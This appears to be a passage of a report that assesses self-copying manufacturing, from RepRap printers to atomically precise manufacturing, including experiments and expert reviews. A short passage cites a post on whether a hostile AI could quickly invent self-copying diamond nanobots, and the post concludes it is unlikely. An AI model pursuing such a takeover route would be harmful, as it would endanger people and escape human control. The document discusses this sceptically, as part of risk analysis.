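The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap 3D printer project at the University of Bath in the mid-2000s. He planned for the printer to print its own plastic parts and for people to buy the rest and assemble the copy. In return, the machine would make useful things for them. He compared this to bees carrying pollen in exchange for nectar.

The first copy of a RepRap printer was finished in May 2008 and worked as well as its parent. Printed parts made up 48% of its parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners were 73% of all the parts, so including them lowered the printed share to 13%. The later Mendel model weighed 7 kg, and its 1.1 litres of printed plastic made up at most a fifth of that. RepRap's website later put the self-made share at 70%.

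RepRap owners had to buy the steel rods, belts, motors, electronics and power supply, and Bowyer's team wanted every bought part to be cheap and easy to find. They ruled out printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because a RepRap was unlikely ever to make either.

At its normal settings, a Mendel needs 58 hours to print the plastic for a copy, so the number of machines could in principle have doubled every two and a half days. Jones and colleagues estimate that it grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling roughly every three months. Even that rate overstates how fast the printers were copied, because the total includes an unknown number of machines that people built from laser-cut kits.

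Bowyer argued that RepRaps could overtake a factory machine by growing exponentially. If a moulding machine makes 10,000 combs an hour, and a RepRap makes one comb and one copy of itself per day, the RepRaps will be making more combs per day than the machine after 18 days. The arithmetic is right, but this didn't happen. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) explains that printers needed a lot of attention and their owners wanted to print other things. Meanwhile, the price of a set of printed parts fell from about $120 to between $10 and $20 in four years, which made copying hardly worth anyone's time.

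Robots could supply the attention RepRap lacked in an industrial explosion, so this part of RepRap's failure is weak evidence against self-copying machines. A more serious problem was that mass-produced printers were cheaper than home-made copies because factories had economies of scale, and printing was slower for many parts. Hackaday's *A Close Look at the Prusa i3 MK3* (2018) looks at two plain printed brackets in a descendant of RepRap. A worker with a drill press and a vise could make a dozen stronger aluminium ones in the time it takes to print one.

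The designs therefore moved away from self-copying. The Prusa i3 had a metal plate for a frame, which some in the community disliked because it left less for the printer to make (Hackaday, *Interview with a Printer*, 2014). Other printers used aluminium bars from factories in China. The CORE One, which Prusa began shipping in 2025, has a steel shell (iFixit, *Prusa CORE One*).

However, printers do make printer parts on a large scale. Prusa Research runs more than 700 of its own machines around the clock. Its founder, Josef Průša, calls this "self-replication at scale" in Raspberry Pi's *Meet Josef Prusa, founder of Prusa3D*, but says he never tried to push it further than was reasonable. The company prints parts that are complicated or whose design may change, and moulds or buys the rest.

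### Which parts are worth printing

Other manufacturers have made similar choices. General Electric prints a fuel nozzle for airliner engines, and had made 100,000 by 2021. The nozzle used to consist of about 20 pieces. Apple prints the titanium cases of some of its watches, which it says takes half as much raw metal as before. A few makers of expensive sports cars use printed aluminium structures, but they build very few cars.

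The American company Relativity Space tried to print most of a rocket. Its first rocket, Terran 1, was about 85% printed by mass and flew once, in March 2023, without reaching orbit. Weeks later the company announced that it would use ordinary aluminium barrels for the main tank sections of its next rocket, mainly to build it sooner, and keep printing the more complicated parts. A tank wall is about the simplest shape in a rocket, so printing it offers little benefit for the time it takes.

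Two newer processes might change this balance. One, area-wide melting, uses a patterned beam to melt a whole patch of powder at once instead of tracing lines. The metal can then stay molten longer at a lower beam intensity, which avoids the boiling. But to match the casting line's 1,180 kg an hour, lasers would still have to put about 340 kilowatts into the aluminium, as much as 850 lasers of 400 watts each would deliver with no losses.

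Binder-based printing uses glue instead of lasers. Print heads spray the glue onto the powder across the whole width of the bed, and a furnace later fuses hundreds of parts at once. The main difficulty is that parts shrink in the furnace. If powder fills 60% of the space before firing and the finished part is solid, every length shrinks by about 16%, and a part with both thick and thin sections can warp. The process therefore suits small parts better than machine frames. Desktop Metal, one of the best-known makers of these printers, filed for bankruptcy in July 2025, but this followed a long fight over a merger, so it is weak evidence about the process.

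For bulk structures, either process would have to cut the equipment needed per kilogram at least a hundredfold, so another tenfold gain like the one Cooper and colleagues found would not be enough.

Printing can do more to shorten the waits. Prusa allows three to four months for a mould. A printer working at 0.3 kg an hour could build a 100 kg steel mould in two weeks, and machining its surfaces might take another two. In an economy that doubles every six months, that one-month wait would add 12% to the mould's cost, compared with 41% for the car-door dies. Printing could also shorten the wait for fixtures and for spare parts needed to restart a stopped line.

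Printers can also make the first few thousand parts of a new machine while the moulds are still being made. If engineers find a design fault in those parts, they can fix it by changing the file instead of making a new mould.

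## The proposal for atomically precise manufacturing

In atomically precise manufacturing (APM), machines would build products by adding a few atoms at a time at chosen places. A 3D printer, by comparison, lays down beads of plastic a few million atoms wide, without controlling how the molecules inside them are arranged. APM's main proponents think an APM factory could copy itself in about an hour, almost 9,000 times faster than the one-year baseline. Nobody has built such a factory, and the proposal consists of designs and calculations.

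### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

Richard Feynman raised the idea in 1959, in the same lecture in which he proposed the shrinking machine shop. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) saw nothing in the laws of physics against moving things atom by atom, as long as the final arrangement is chemically stable. A physicist could then make any substance a chemist drew by putting the atoms where the chemist wanted them. But Feynman expected that chemists would learn to make everything by their own methods before physicists could do this. He also thought very small machines could be copied exactly. Two large machines are never exactly the same size, but a machine 100 atoms high matches its copy exactly if its height is right to within half a percent.

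The American engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this into a programme. In a 1981 paper, he argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery that would position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the assembler, a device that could bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. As Freitas and Merkle point out, Drexler also wrote there that assemblers won't be able to build everything that could exist. *Nanosystems* (1992) contains the physics and engineering calculations behind the proposal.

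### Making bonds by pushing molecules together

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist looks for conditions in which most collisions give the right product. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would carry a reactive molecule to one spot on the workpiece and press it into place. Drexler compares the tool to a stapler that holds a single staple. The tool would arrive loaded with a few atoms, attach them and go back to be reloaded.

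*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes one of Drexler's examples, in which a tool adds carbon to a structure. A double bond holds the carbon atom at the tip of the tool.

1. The machine pushes the tip against two carbon atoms in the workpiece that share a strained double bond, and the new atom inserts itself there.
2. The tool turns by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the new atom and the tip.
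3. The tool pulls away, which breaks the other bond and leaves the atom behind.

Heat makes this difficult. Everything at room temperature jitters, so the tip may touch down in the wrong place. If the arm behaves like a spring with stiffness k_s, its typical positional error is

Δx = √(kT / k_s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In 2013 Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, considered a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. The typical error is then 0.014 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). He thinks that a machine can typically tolerate an error of about 0.15 nm, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Pushing the arm that far off takes an energy of ½ · k_s · (0.15 nm)², and the chance that heat supplies it at a given moment is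 very roughly exp(−energy/kT).

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical error | Energy of a 0.15 nm miss, divided by kT | Rough chance of such a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.014 nm | 54 | 3 in 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 27 | 2 in 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.029 nm | 14 | 1 in a million |

Halving the stiffness from 20 to 10 makes a miss more than 500 billion times as likely. Drexler therefore wants short, thick arms made of diamond-like material. He estimates that heat causes an error in about one in 10¹⁵ operations, a far more cautious estimate than the one in the first row of the table.

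### From mills to finished products

Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculates that a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of product. Making a kilogram an hour would take more than 10¹⁶ such arms working in parallel.

The factory proposed in *Nanosystems* would combine special-purpose and general-purpose machines. Molecular mills would do the repetitive work, with one conveyor belt carrying reactive molecules and another carrying workpieces. The same reaction would take place each time the belts brought a pair together. According to Freitas and Merkle, the mills would make a variety of building blocks between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a millimetre across. Computer-controlled arms would then join the blocks into larger and larger pieces. The raw material would be a solution of small organic molecules,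 and a sorting mechanism at the entrance would pick out the right ones and turn them the right way round.

Convergent assembly joins small pieces into larger ones in stages. Freitas and Merkle work through a simple version in which each machine makes a cube out of eight cubes half as wide. Thirty doublings take the width from one nanometre to one metre. Suppose the last machine takes 100 seconds per cube. A machine half its size works twice as fast, so four of them can make the eight cubes it needs in the same 100 seconds. Sixteen machines a quarter of its size can supply those four, and every earlier stage can keep pace in the same way.

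The whole factory would fill about 16 cubic metres and make a cubic metre of product every 100 seconds, so it could make its own volume in about 27 minutes. That figure depends on the assumption that handling the smallest blocks takes a ten-millionth of a second. If handling took 100 times longer at every stage, the factory would need nearly two days to make its own volume.

*Nanosystems* is a little more conservative. The factory it describes would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour. If the factory could make all its own parts, it would copy itself in about an hour.

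The scaling laws imply that machinery a million times smaller makes a million times more per kilogram. The whole system can't reach that rate, because its largest arms still have to put the last pieces together at ordinary speeds. In his 2013 article, Drexler therefore expects a complete system to make about as much per kilogram as the final assembly stage of an ordinary factory. The gain comes mostly from shrinking everything that happens before final assembly, which today takes smelters, presses and machine shops, into a small part of one box.

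Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described assemblers that copy themselves and warned that they could threaten life on Earth. His later factory designs contain no such free-moving machines. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, his 2004 paper with Phoenix, *Safe exponential manufacturing*, stresses the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-replicating machines. Using desktop factories doesn't slow growth, because they can still make more factories.

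### How anyone might build the first factory

Feynman's shrinking machine shop would reach about 1/4000 of normal size after six steps, each shrinking it to a quarter of its previous size. He estimated that a car would still work at that scale, but its tolerances would be only about ten atoms wide. Arms 100 nanometres long would need at least five more steps and new designs. Feynman called the programme very long and very difficult.

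By 2003 Drexler thought that progress in chemistry favoured starting from molecules. *Nanosystems* works backwards from the finished factory to things chemists can already make. Going by its contents page in reverse, chemists would first design large molecules, such as proteins or DNA, that join together on their own in a liquid. Some of the resulting devices would position small building blocks, still in liquid. Those devices would make better ones, until one could build a sealed, dry workspace for making diamond-like parts.

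A third route uses scanning-probe microscopes, which move a needle ending in a few atoms across a surface and can also push atoms around. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, considers it almost certain that the first simple assembler will be a full-sized device, perhaps a modified microscope of this kind. Freitas and Merkle report that the smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, so a single microscope placing one atom per second would need nearly eight months to build it.

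Such a small machine could tolerate a much higher error rate than a mature factory, up to one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, with one operation per atom, about four in five copies would have no errors.

Drexler acknowledges a trade-off between what people can build and what they can calculate. Stiff, diamond-like machines are relatively easy to simulate because they can hardly change shape, but they are among the hardest things to make. Proteins are much easier to make but harder to predict, since they fold and flex. The calculations are therefore more reliable for the finished factory than for the first steps towards it.

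### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers", as Foresight Institute quotes him. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold every atom in a reaction to control it. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit around the reaction site. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay there.

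In letters that Baum published, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a reactive molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so one handle can move all of them. Ribosomes, the structures in living cells that make proteins, already join molecules in a programmed order without holding each atom. The carbon example also deals with stickiness, at least in theory, because the twist weakens the tool's hold before the tool pulls away.

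Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but argued that they work only in water and so can't make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said the machine would hold the molecules in the best alignment while they collided more than a trillion times a second, and nearby groups of atoms could reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent. With well-chosen reactants, he expected millions of reliable steps a second.

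Drexler had the stronger argument about whether controlled chemistry needs water. Chemists already grow diamond and silicon from gases, and enzymes can work in some organic solvents. In a letter printed in 2004 and included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that water is necessary.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but mostly not the desired one, because that requires all the atoms involved to move along a particular path. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions work reliably this way. Drexler advised changing the conditions or choosing a different product when a reaction goes wrong, but this doesn't show how many reactions would work reliably.

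How much this matters depends on how many reactions a factory needs. Freitas and Merkle count only carbon and hydrogen atoms when they estimate the energy needed to copy their assembler. A short list of reactions might therefore be enough for a factory to copy itself, but not to make much of what an economy uses.

### Surfaces, errors, friction and heat

Two physicists at British universities, Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, raised more detailed objections in the mid-2000s. Jones, whose book *Soft Machines* appeared in 2004, argued that living cells use random motion and stickiness, while Drexler's designs have to overcome both. Moriarty, who moves atoms with scanning probes, pressed Phoenix in their correspondence for a complete sequence of reactions, including how to make the tool tip and what to do when a step fails.

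One of their concerns was that an atom at the surface of a crystal lacks some of its neighbours, so it may shift and bond to another surface atom. In a gear a few nanometres wide, a large share of the atoms are at the surface, so the part may not keep its designed shape. Proponents would cap the surfaces with hydrogen and use only shapes calculated to be stable. This answers the concern well for finished parts, but less well for half-built ones, which need open bonds where the next atoms will go.

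Errors are a harder problem. A diamond cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 176 billion atoms, and the table assumes one operation per atom.

| Errors per operation | Average errors per block | Share of blocks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.18 | 84% |
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 18 | about 1 in 44 million |

Throwing away bad blocks works well until the error rate reaches a threshold, and then output collapses. Inspecting smaller pieces would help a great deal. At the error rate in the last row, 98% of blocks a tenth as wide would be flawless, though the factory would need a way to detect one misplaced atom among 176 million. Parts could also have enough redundancy to work with a few atoms out of place.

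The error rate of one in 10¹⁵ comes from calculation. Ribosomes, Drexler's working example, add a wrong building block about once every few thousand steps. They show that a molecular machine can carry out reactions in a set order, but they are no evidence that one can do it a hundred billion times more reliably.

Jones also doubted that parts would slide as easily as Drexler assumed. Small machines have a lot of surface for their weight, so friction could waste much of their power. Drexler answers that stiff surfaces whose atoms don't line up should slide with little resistance, and that drag is lower at lower speeds. If drag is proportional to speed, running a mill half as fast halves the heat per part but also halves its output.

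The reactions also produce heat. Freitas and Merkle assume that every new bond wastes as much energy as the bond contains, or at least 56 MJ per kilogram of carbon. A one-kilogram factory making a kilogram an hour would give off more than 15 kilowatts, about as much as ten small room heaters. Drexler expects mills to do better by recovering energy from reactions that release it, and *Nanosystems* includes designs for cooling.

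Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. He uses only textbook physics, leaves large safety margins and aims to establish a lower limit on performance. If his calculations are correct, they show that a finished factory would break no known physical law, but they can't show that anyone could build the first one. Drexler has compared such work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik, but rockets had been flying for years by then, and engineers mostly had to make them larger. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a paper by proponents, begins by saying that people must overcome a great many technical challenges just to demonstrate feasibility.

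### What it would add to an industrial explosion

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages, starting with human workers directed by AI, followed by fully automated robot factories and then nanotechnology. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which Davidson talks to MacAskill, calls the third stage atomically precise manufacturing and discusses doubling times of a week. That is much slower than the one-hour doubling time in *Nanosystems*, at which a one-kilogram factory would become a billion tonnes of factories in 40 hours.

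Energy would almost immediately limit this growth. If factories run on sunlight and use 56 MJ for each kilogram they make, the supply of solar panels has to grow as fast as the number of factories. If the factories could make Binder's plastic-film panel, which weighs 100 grams per square metre, each panel would take about 1.6 days to generate the energy used to make it. Even if the factories took no energy to build and there were no delays, the number of panels would take at least about a day to double.

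Binder left APM out of his solar design but considered whether it would escape the limits he found. Batteries made atom by atom would still store energy in the same chemical bonds, and cables would still need enough metal to carry the current, so an APM economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days for an APM economy that did everything next to its panels. APM might therefore make the energy supply grow only a few times faster than his plastic-film system would. It could help more with the long supply chains for robots and chips.

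APM might also arrive before any industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar mention that even the first doublings could take less than a year if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence might then never need to build millions of robots or large factories, because a few kilograms of equipment would be enough to start. Drexler's work gives this idea some support. Development would need little material, and computers can simulate machines of this kind well.

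However, the early steps depend on flexible molecules and untried reactions, which are the hardest to simulate, so the speed of laboratory work would limit progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development took ten generations of devices and each needed three months in the laboratory. That would take two and a half years, during which an economy doubling every year would become almost six times larger. APM would still arrive before ordinary factories had come close to their limits, and its later growth could easily make up for the delay. But if one step needed a reaction that doesn't exist, faster thinking would only show sooner that this route to APM couldn't work.

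## Laboratory results and expert reviews of atomically precise manufacturing

Experimenters have moved single atoms since 1990, but nobody has yet built a working machine part one atom at a time. That year, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled the company's name by dragging 35 xenon atoms across very cold nickel, which took about 22 hours. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a fine needle so close to a surface that electrons jump the gap.

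Xenon bonds only weakly to nickel, whereas atomically precise manufacturing needs atoms joined by strong chemical bonds. In 2003, a group at Osaka University pressed a needle against silicon to pull out a chosen atom, and filled a gap of this kind with another atom. In 2008, researchers at the same university wrote "Si" with 12 silicon atoms in a layer of tin by swapping atoms between the needle and the surface. They did this at room temperature in about an hour and a half, a rate of about eight atoms an hour.

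### Patterning silicon by removing hydrogen

The fastest atom-by-atom method, described in *Model-based Control of the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (2023), removes hydrogen atoms from silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen. Current from the microscope's needle breaks one silicon–hydrogen bond, the hydrogen leaves, and the bare silicon atom quickly bonds to the next suitable molecule that touches it. If researchers then let in a gas that contains phosphorus, the phosphorus settles only where hydrogen is missing. Physicists use this method to make experimental parts for quantum computers.

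In a chapter of *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), Owen, Fowler and Moheimani put the speed at about 100 atoms a second. A higher voltage raises it to around 1,000 a second but loses atomic precision. Finished devices take much longer to make than these rates imply. Another chapter reports that one small device took more than two weeks of an operator's time. The needle has to end in a single atom, and any contact with the surface can change its tip.

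*Robust incorporation in multi-donor patches created using atomic-precision advanced manufacturing* (2022) measured how often hydrogen left each site in and around a small target window, and its model predicts that many errors in removing hydrogen correct themselves when the phosphorus settles. *Passivation of dangling bonds on hydrogenated Si(100)-2×1* (2017) showed that experimenters can also repair a mistake by using the needle to put a hydrogen atom back on a chosen site.

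A microgram of carbon, about a sixtieth of the weight of a grain of table salt, contains 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. If a needle could place carbon atoms as fast as these needles remove hydrogen, placing that many would take 16 million years at 100 atoms a second, or about 700 billion years at the Osaka rate of eight an hour. Finishing in one year would take 16 million needles at the faster rate. Owen and his co-authors consider an array of four or nine needles the next step.

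### Attempts with diamond

*Nanosystems* calls for diamond-like parts, and most of the work on making them has been theoretical. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a set of nine tool tips that could, in theory, build one another out of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. This partly met Moriarty's request to Phoenix for a complete reaction sequence.

The same year, Moriarty won a British government grant of about £1.7 million to test such reactions at the University of Nottingham over five years. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other by mechanical force alone, and studied how the state of the needle's tip affects the measurements. It published no diamond structure, and apparently nobody else has built one this way.

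### Pressing carbon onto silicon

The Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies has gone further, using silicon as the base. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of its papers. In Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, the company's researchers dealt with the unknown shape of the needle's tip by reversing the roles of needle and surface:

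1. Chemists make a cage-shaped molecule with three legs. On top it carries a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. The researchers scatter these molecules over a silicon wafer, where some of them land upright.
2. They bring a silicon probe with a flat top, tens of nanometres wide, close to the wafer. Because each molecule is much sharper than the probe, the microscope shows the probe's surface, atom by atom.
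3. A voltage knocks off the iodine and leaves the carbon ready to react.
4. They turn the voltage off, line the molecule up with the chosen spot on the probe, push the two together and pull them apart. If nothing has changed, they push a little further, 50 trillionths of a metre at a time.
5. They use a fresh molecule to inspect the result and carry out the next reaction.

Barrera and colleagues used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe. Two 2026 papers report adding carbon and removing silicon: *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues) and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues). The table combines the results of all three papers.

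| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

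Preparing the site made a large difference. On bare silicon, the carbon could settle in several positions, and the molecule often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Cowie and colleagues covered the probe with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms, which left the carbon pair only one good place to bond. To remove silicon reliably, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which binds the carbon pair more tightly. They attribute the perfect score to this change, although they also shortened the molecule's legs.

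These success rates are high for a first demonstration but very low for manufacturing. All four steps from the first carbon pair to two four-atom chains would succeed in about 70% of attempts. If each step worked 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. Even 163 successes without a failure show only that the error rate is probably below 2%. That count also does not account for cases in which the tool loosened a second silicon atom, which the researchers then had to pick up.

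The largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, in nine pairs. The smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* has 20 million atoms and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations.

The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, although silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Each molecule works only once. The papers do not report the time per operation. If each took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the method would place 12 carbon atoms an hour, close to the Osaka rate. The company has a financial interest in the results and does not publish the underlying data, although academics can request them. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

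### Building with DNA and proteins

Self-assembling molecules avoid the speed problem because billions of copies form at once. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at Caltech mixed a long strand of viral DNA with a couple of hundred short strands, each designed to stick to separate parts of the long one. As the mixture cooled over about two hours, the short strands folded the long one into stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across. One drop held some 50 billion of these shapes, weighing about 0.4 micrograms in total. A needle placing 100 atoms a second would take millions of years to assemble the same weight.

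The disadvantage of building with DNA is coarser control. Rothemund could place a feature only to within about six nanometres, or several dozen atoms. Proteins allow finer control and more varied chemistry, and AI has made them much easier to design. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, a program that generates new protein shapes. In laboratory tests, about a fifth of the proteins it designed to bind a particular target did so. The laboratory had earlier designed proteins that fit together like an axle and a ring, but they had no power source to turn the ring.

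Chemists have also built simple molecular assembly lines. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a DNA "walker" that moved along a track past three stations, each of which could either add a gold particle to it or not, so the line could make eight different products. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. Each bond takes about half a day, while a ribosome makes more than ten a second. But about 10¹⁸ of these machines worked at the same time, so they produced milligrams.

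These devices are too soft to position molecules the way Drexler's factory arms would. Take a square bar five times as long as it is thick, clamped at one end. Its resistance to being pushed sideways is

k = E · w / 500

where w is its thickness and E is the stiffness of its material. For diamond E is about 1,000 gigapascals, and for protein it is very roughly 3. To reach the 20 newtons per metre that Drexler considered, a diamond bar would have to be 10 nanometres thick. A protein bar would have to be about 3 micrometres thick and would take up nearly 40 million times the volume.

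Enzymes and ribosomes avoid this problem because they hold the reacting molecules in a close-fitting pocket and need no long arms. But a pocket that fits one set of molecules doesn't fit others, so a machine that works this way can't easily switch products. Proteins also generally need water to keep their shape, and the carbon tips in Drexler's designs would react with water. Someone would have to use soft machines that work in water to build the first stiff, dry ones, and no published experiment comes close to doing this.

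### What reviewers have concluded

The best-known official review is the US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the first of the three-yearly assessments of the federal nanotechnology programme that Congress required in a 2003 law. Among other things, the committee had to consider whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. It accepted that people could calculate how such a system might perform, but concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and neither could the best research path. The committee favoured funding researchers who could connect such calculations to experiments.

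That judgement still seems fair. The Canadian experiments have since measured error rates for a few reactions, at low temperature and with single-use tools. They provide little evidence of how a factory would perform.

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) is a self-described "shallow investigation" from the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where Binder works. An earlier posting, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, explains that such overviews usually get a fixed amount of time, even if questions remain. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether APM is feasible, how to develop it, or when, if ever, anyone might do so. Its staff and partners interviewed people on both sides, including Drexler, Moriarty and Phoenix. The report is a useful record of expert disagreement, but it contains no new technical analysis that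 could settle the matter.

titotal (2023), a computational physicist who uses that name online, is more sceptical. The post *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* examines whether a hostile AI could quickly invent tiny diamond-like machines that copy themselves. After reviewing the research and putting questions to Moriarty, titotal found that work on diamond mechanosynthesis had largely stalled, and concluded that even a very capable AI would be unlikely to invent such machines in a short time. titotal cautions that the topic is close to, but outside, their speciality. In the comments under *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the evidence irrelevant to the dispute about AI. titotal replied that they were writing about one proposed method and had never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole.

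The Canadian papers appeared after the claim that the field had stalled, so that claim needs updating. The conclusion about speed needs less revision, because even these results are far from a working machine.

Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, also describe the field as being at an early stage. They complain that the literature is dominated by older, speculative papers that pay too little attention to recent advances and practical limits.

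### Whether lack of money explains the slow progress

A common reply to the sceptics is that APM research has had little funding. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, relatively little investment goes into developing APM. Moriarty's grant, for example, would have paid for only a small team. If funding has been this low, the lack of results is weak evidence that APM can't work.

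The Canadian project weakens this reply. In 2019 the Government of Canada promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019), and BetaKit reports that the other C$180 million was to come from Canadian Bank Note, CBN Nano's sister company. The government said the project would be the first in the world to do this kind of manufacturing on a commercial scale. Henderson (2019) reports in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the project was planned to take five years. Seven years later, the largest carbon pattern in CBN Nano's papers has 18 atoms.

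The company may have spent less than planned, and it may have better results that it keeps private. Its progress could also speed up once the probes and tool molecules it had to invent are working. I think the record is good evidence that the early steps are slow for human researchers, but poor evidence about whether a finished factory could run. Drexler's calculations cover the finished factory but not the steps needed to build it.

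### What abundant AI research could change

AI researchers could test far more tool designs on a computer than people can, but small energy differences limit what these tests can predict. When the probe pulls away, either the germanium–carbon bond breaks and leaves the carbon pair on the silicon, or the silicon–carbon bond breaks and the tool keeps the pair. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds in small model molecules as 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon. By those figures the silicon–carbon bond should break slightly more easily, but in the experiments the germanium–carbon bond nearly always broke. A fuller simulation of the tool and the surface reproduced the transfer.

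AI could avoid many such narrow margins by looking for reactions in which the bond strengths differ more. In the redesigned tool that removes silicon, the bond holding the carbon pair has a calculated strength of 5.488 electronvolts, about 0.3 electronvolts more than the silicon–carbon bond. AI is well suited to finding more designs like that, because the work is mostly chemistry and computing.

AI could also take over much of the operator's work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to choose settings for moving carbon monoxide molecules across copper. Other software found the molecules, assigned each one a destination and corrected for drift. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) cites several more papers on automatic atom manipulation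 and preparing needle tips by machine learning. Such software could run around the clock and would help most by reducing the two weeks of expert attention that one device now takes. But carbon monoxide, like xenon, binds only weakly to the metal, so moving it is easier than building with strong bonds.

Robots could build many more instruments too. At ten minutes per carbon pair, one instrument would need about 190 years to place the 20 million atoms of the smallest assembler, even with no mistakes. A thousand instruments could build it in a thousand pieces in about ten weeks, but another machine would then have to join the pieces with atomic precision.

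### Results that would count as progress

Several achievements would make the proposal much more credible, and the first two would also bear on how fast APM could grow:

- A closed cycle of reactions. A tool would place its atoms, pick up new ones from a simple raw material and do the same again, thousands of times. The same set of reactions would also have to make new tools.
- A measured error rate. To show that errors are rarer than one in 100 million, experimenters would need about 300 million operations without a failure. At one a second, that takes nine and a half years on one instrument, so they would need many instruments or much faster ones.
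- Thicker structures at room temperature. Experimenters would have to add layer upon layer of carbon in a planned arrangement.
- A first machine part. A bearing with a ring that turns on its axle would do, especially if someone measured its friction, since Jones and Drexler disagree about how easily such parts would slide.
- Replication by a laboratory with no stake in the result.

The closed cycle matters most for an industrial explosion. As long as every pair of carbon atoms needs its own single-use molecule, atomically precise manufacturing can grow only as fast as the ordinary chemical plants that make those molecules.
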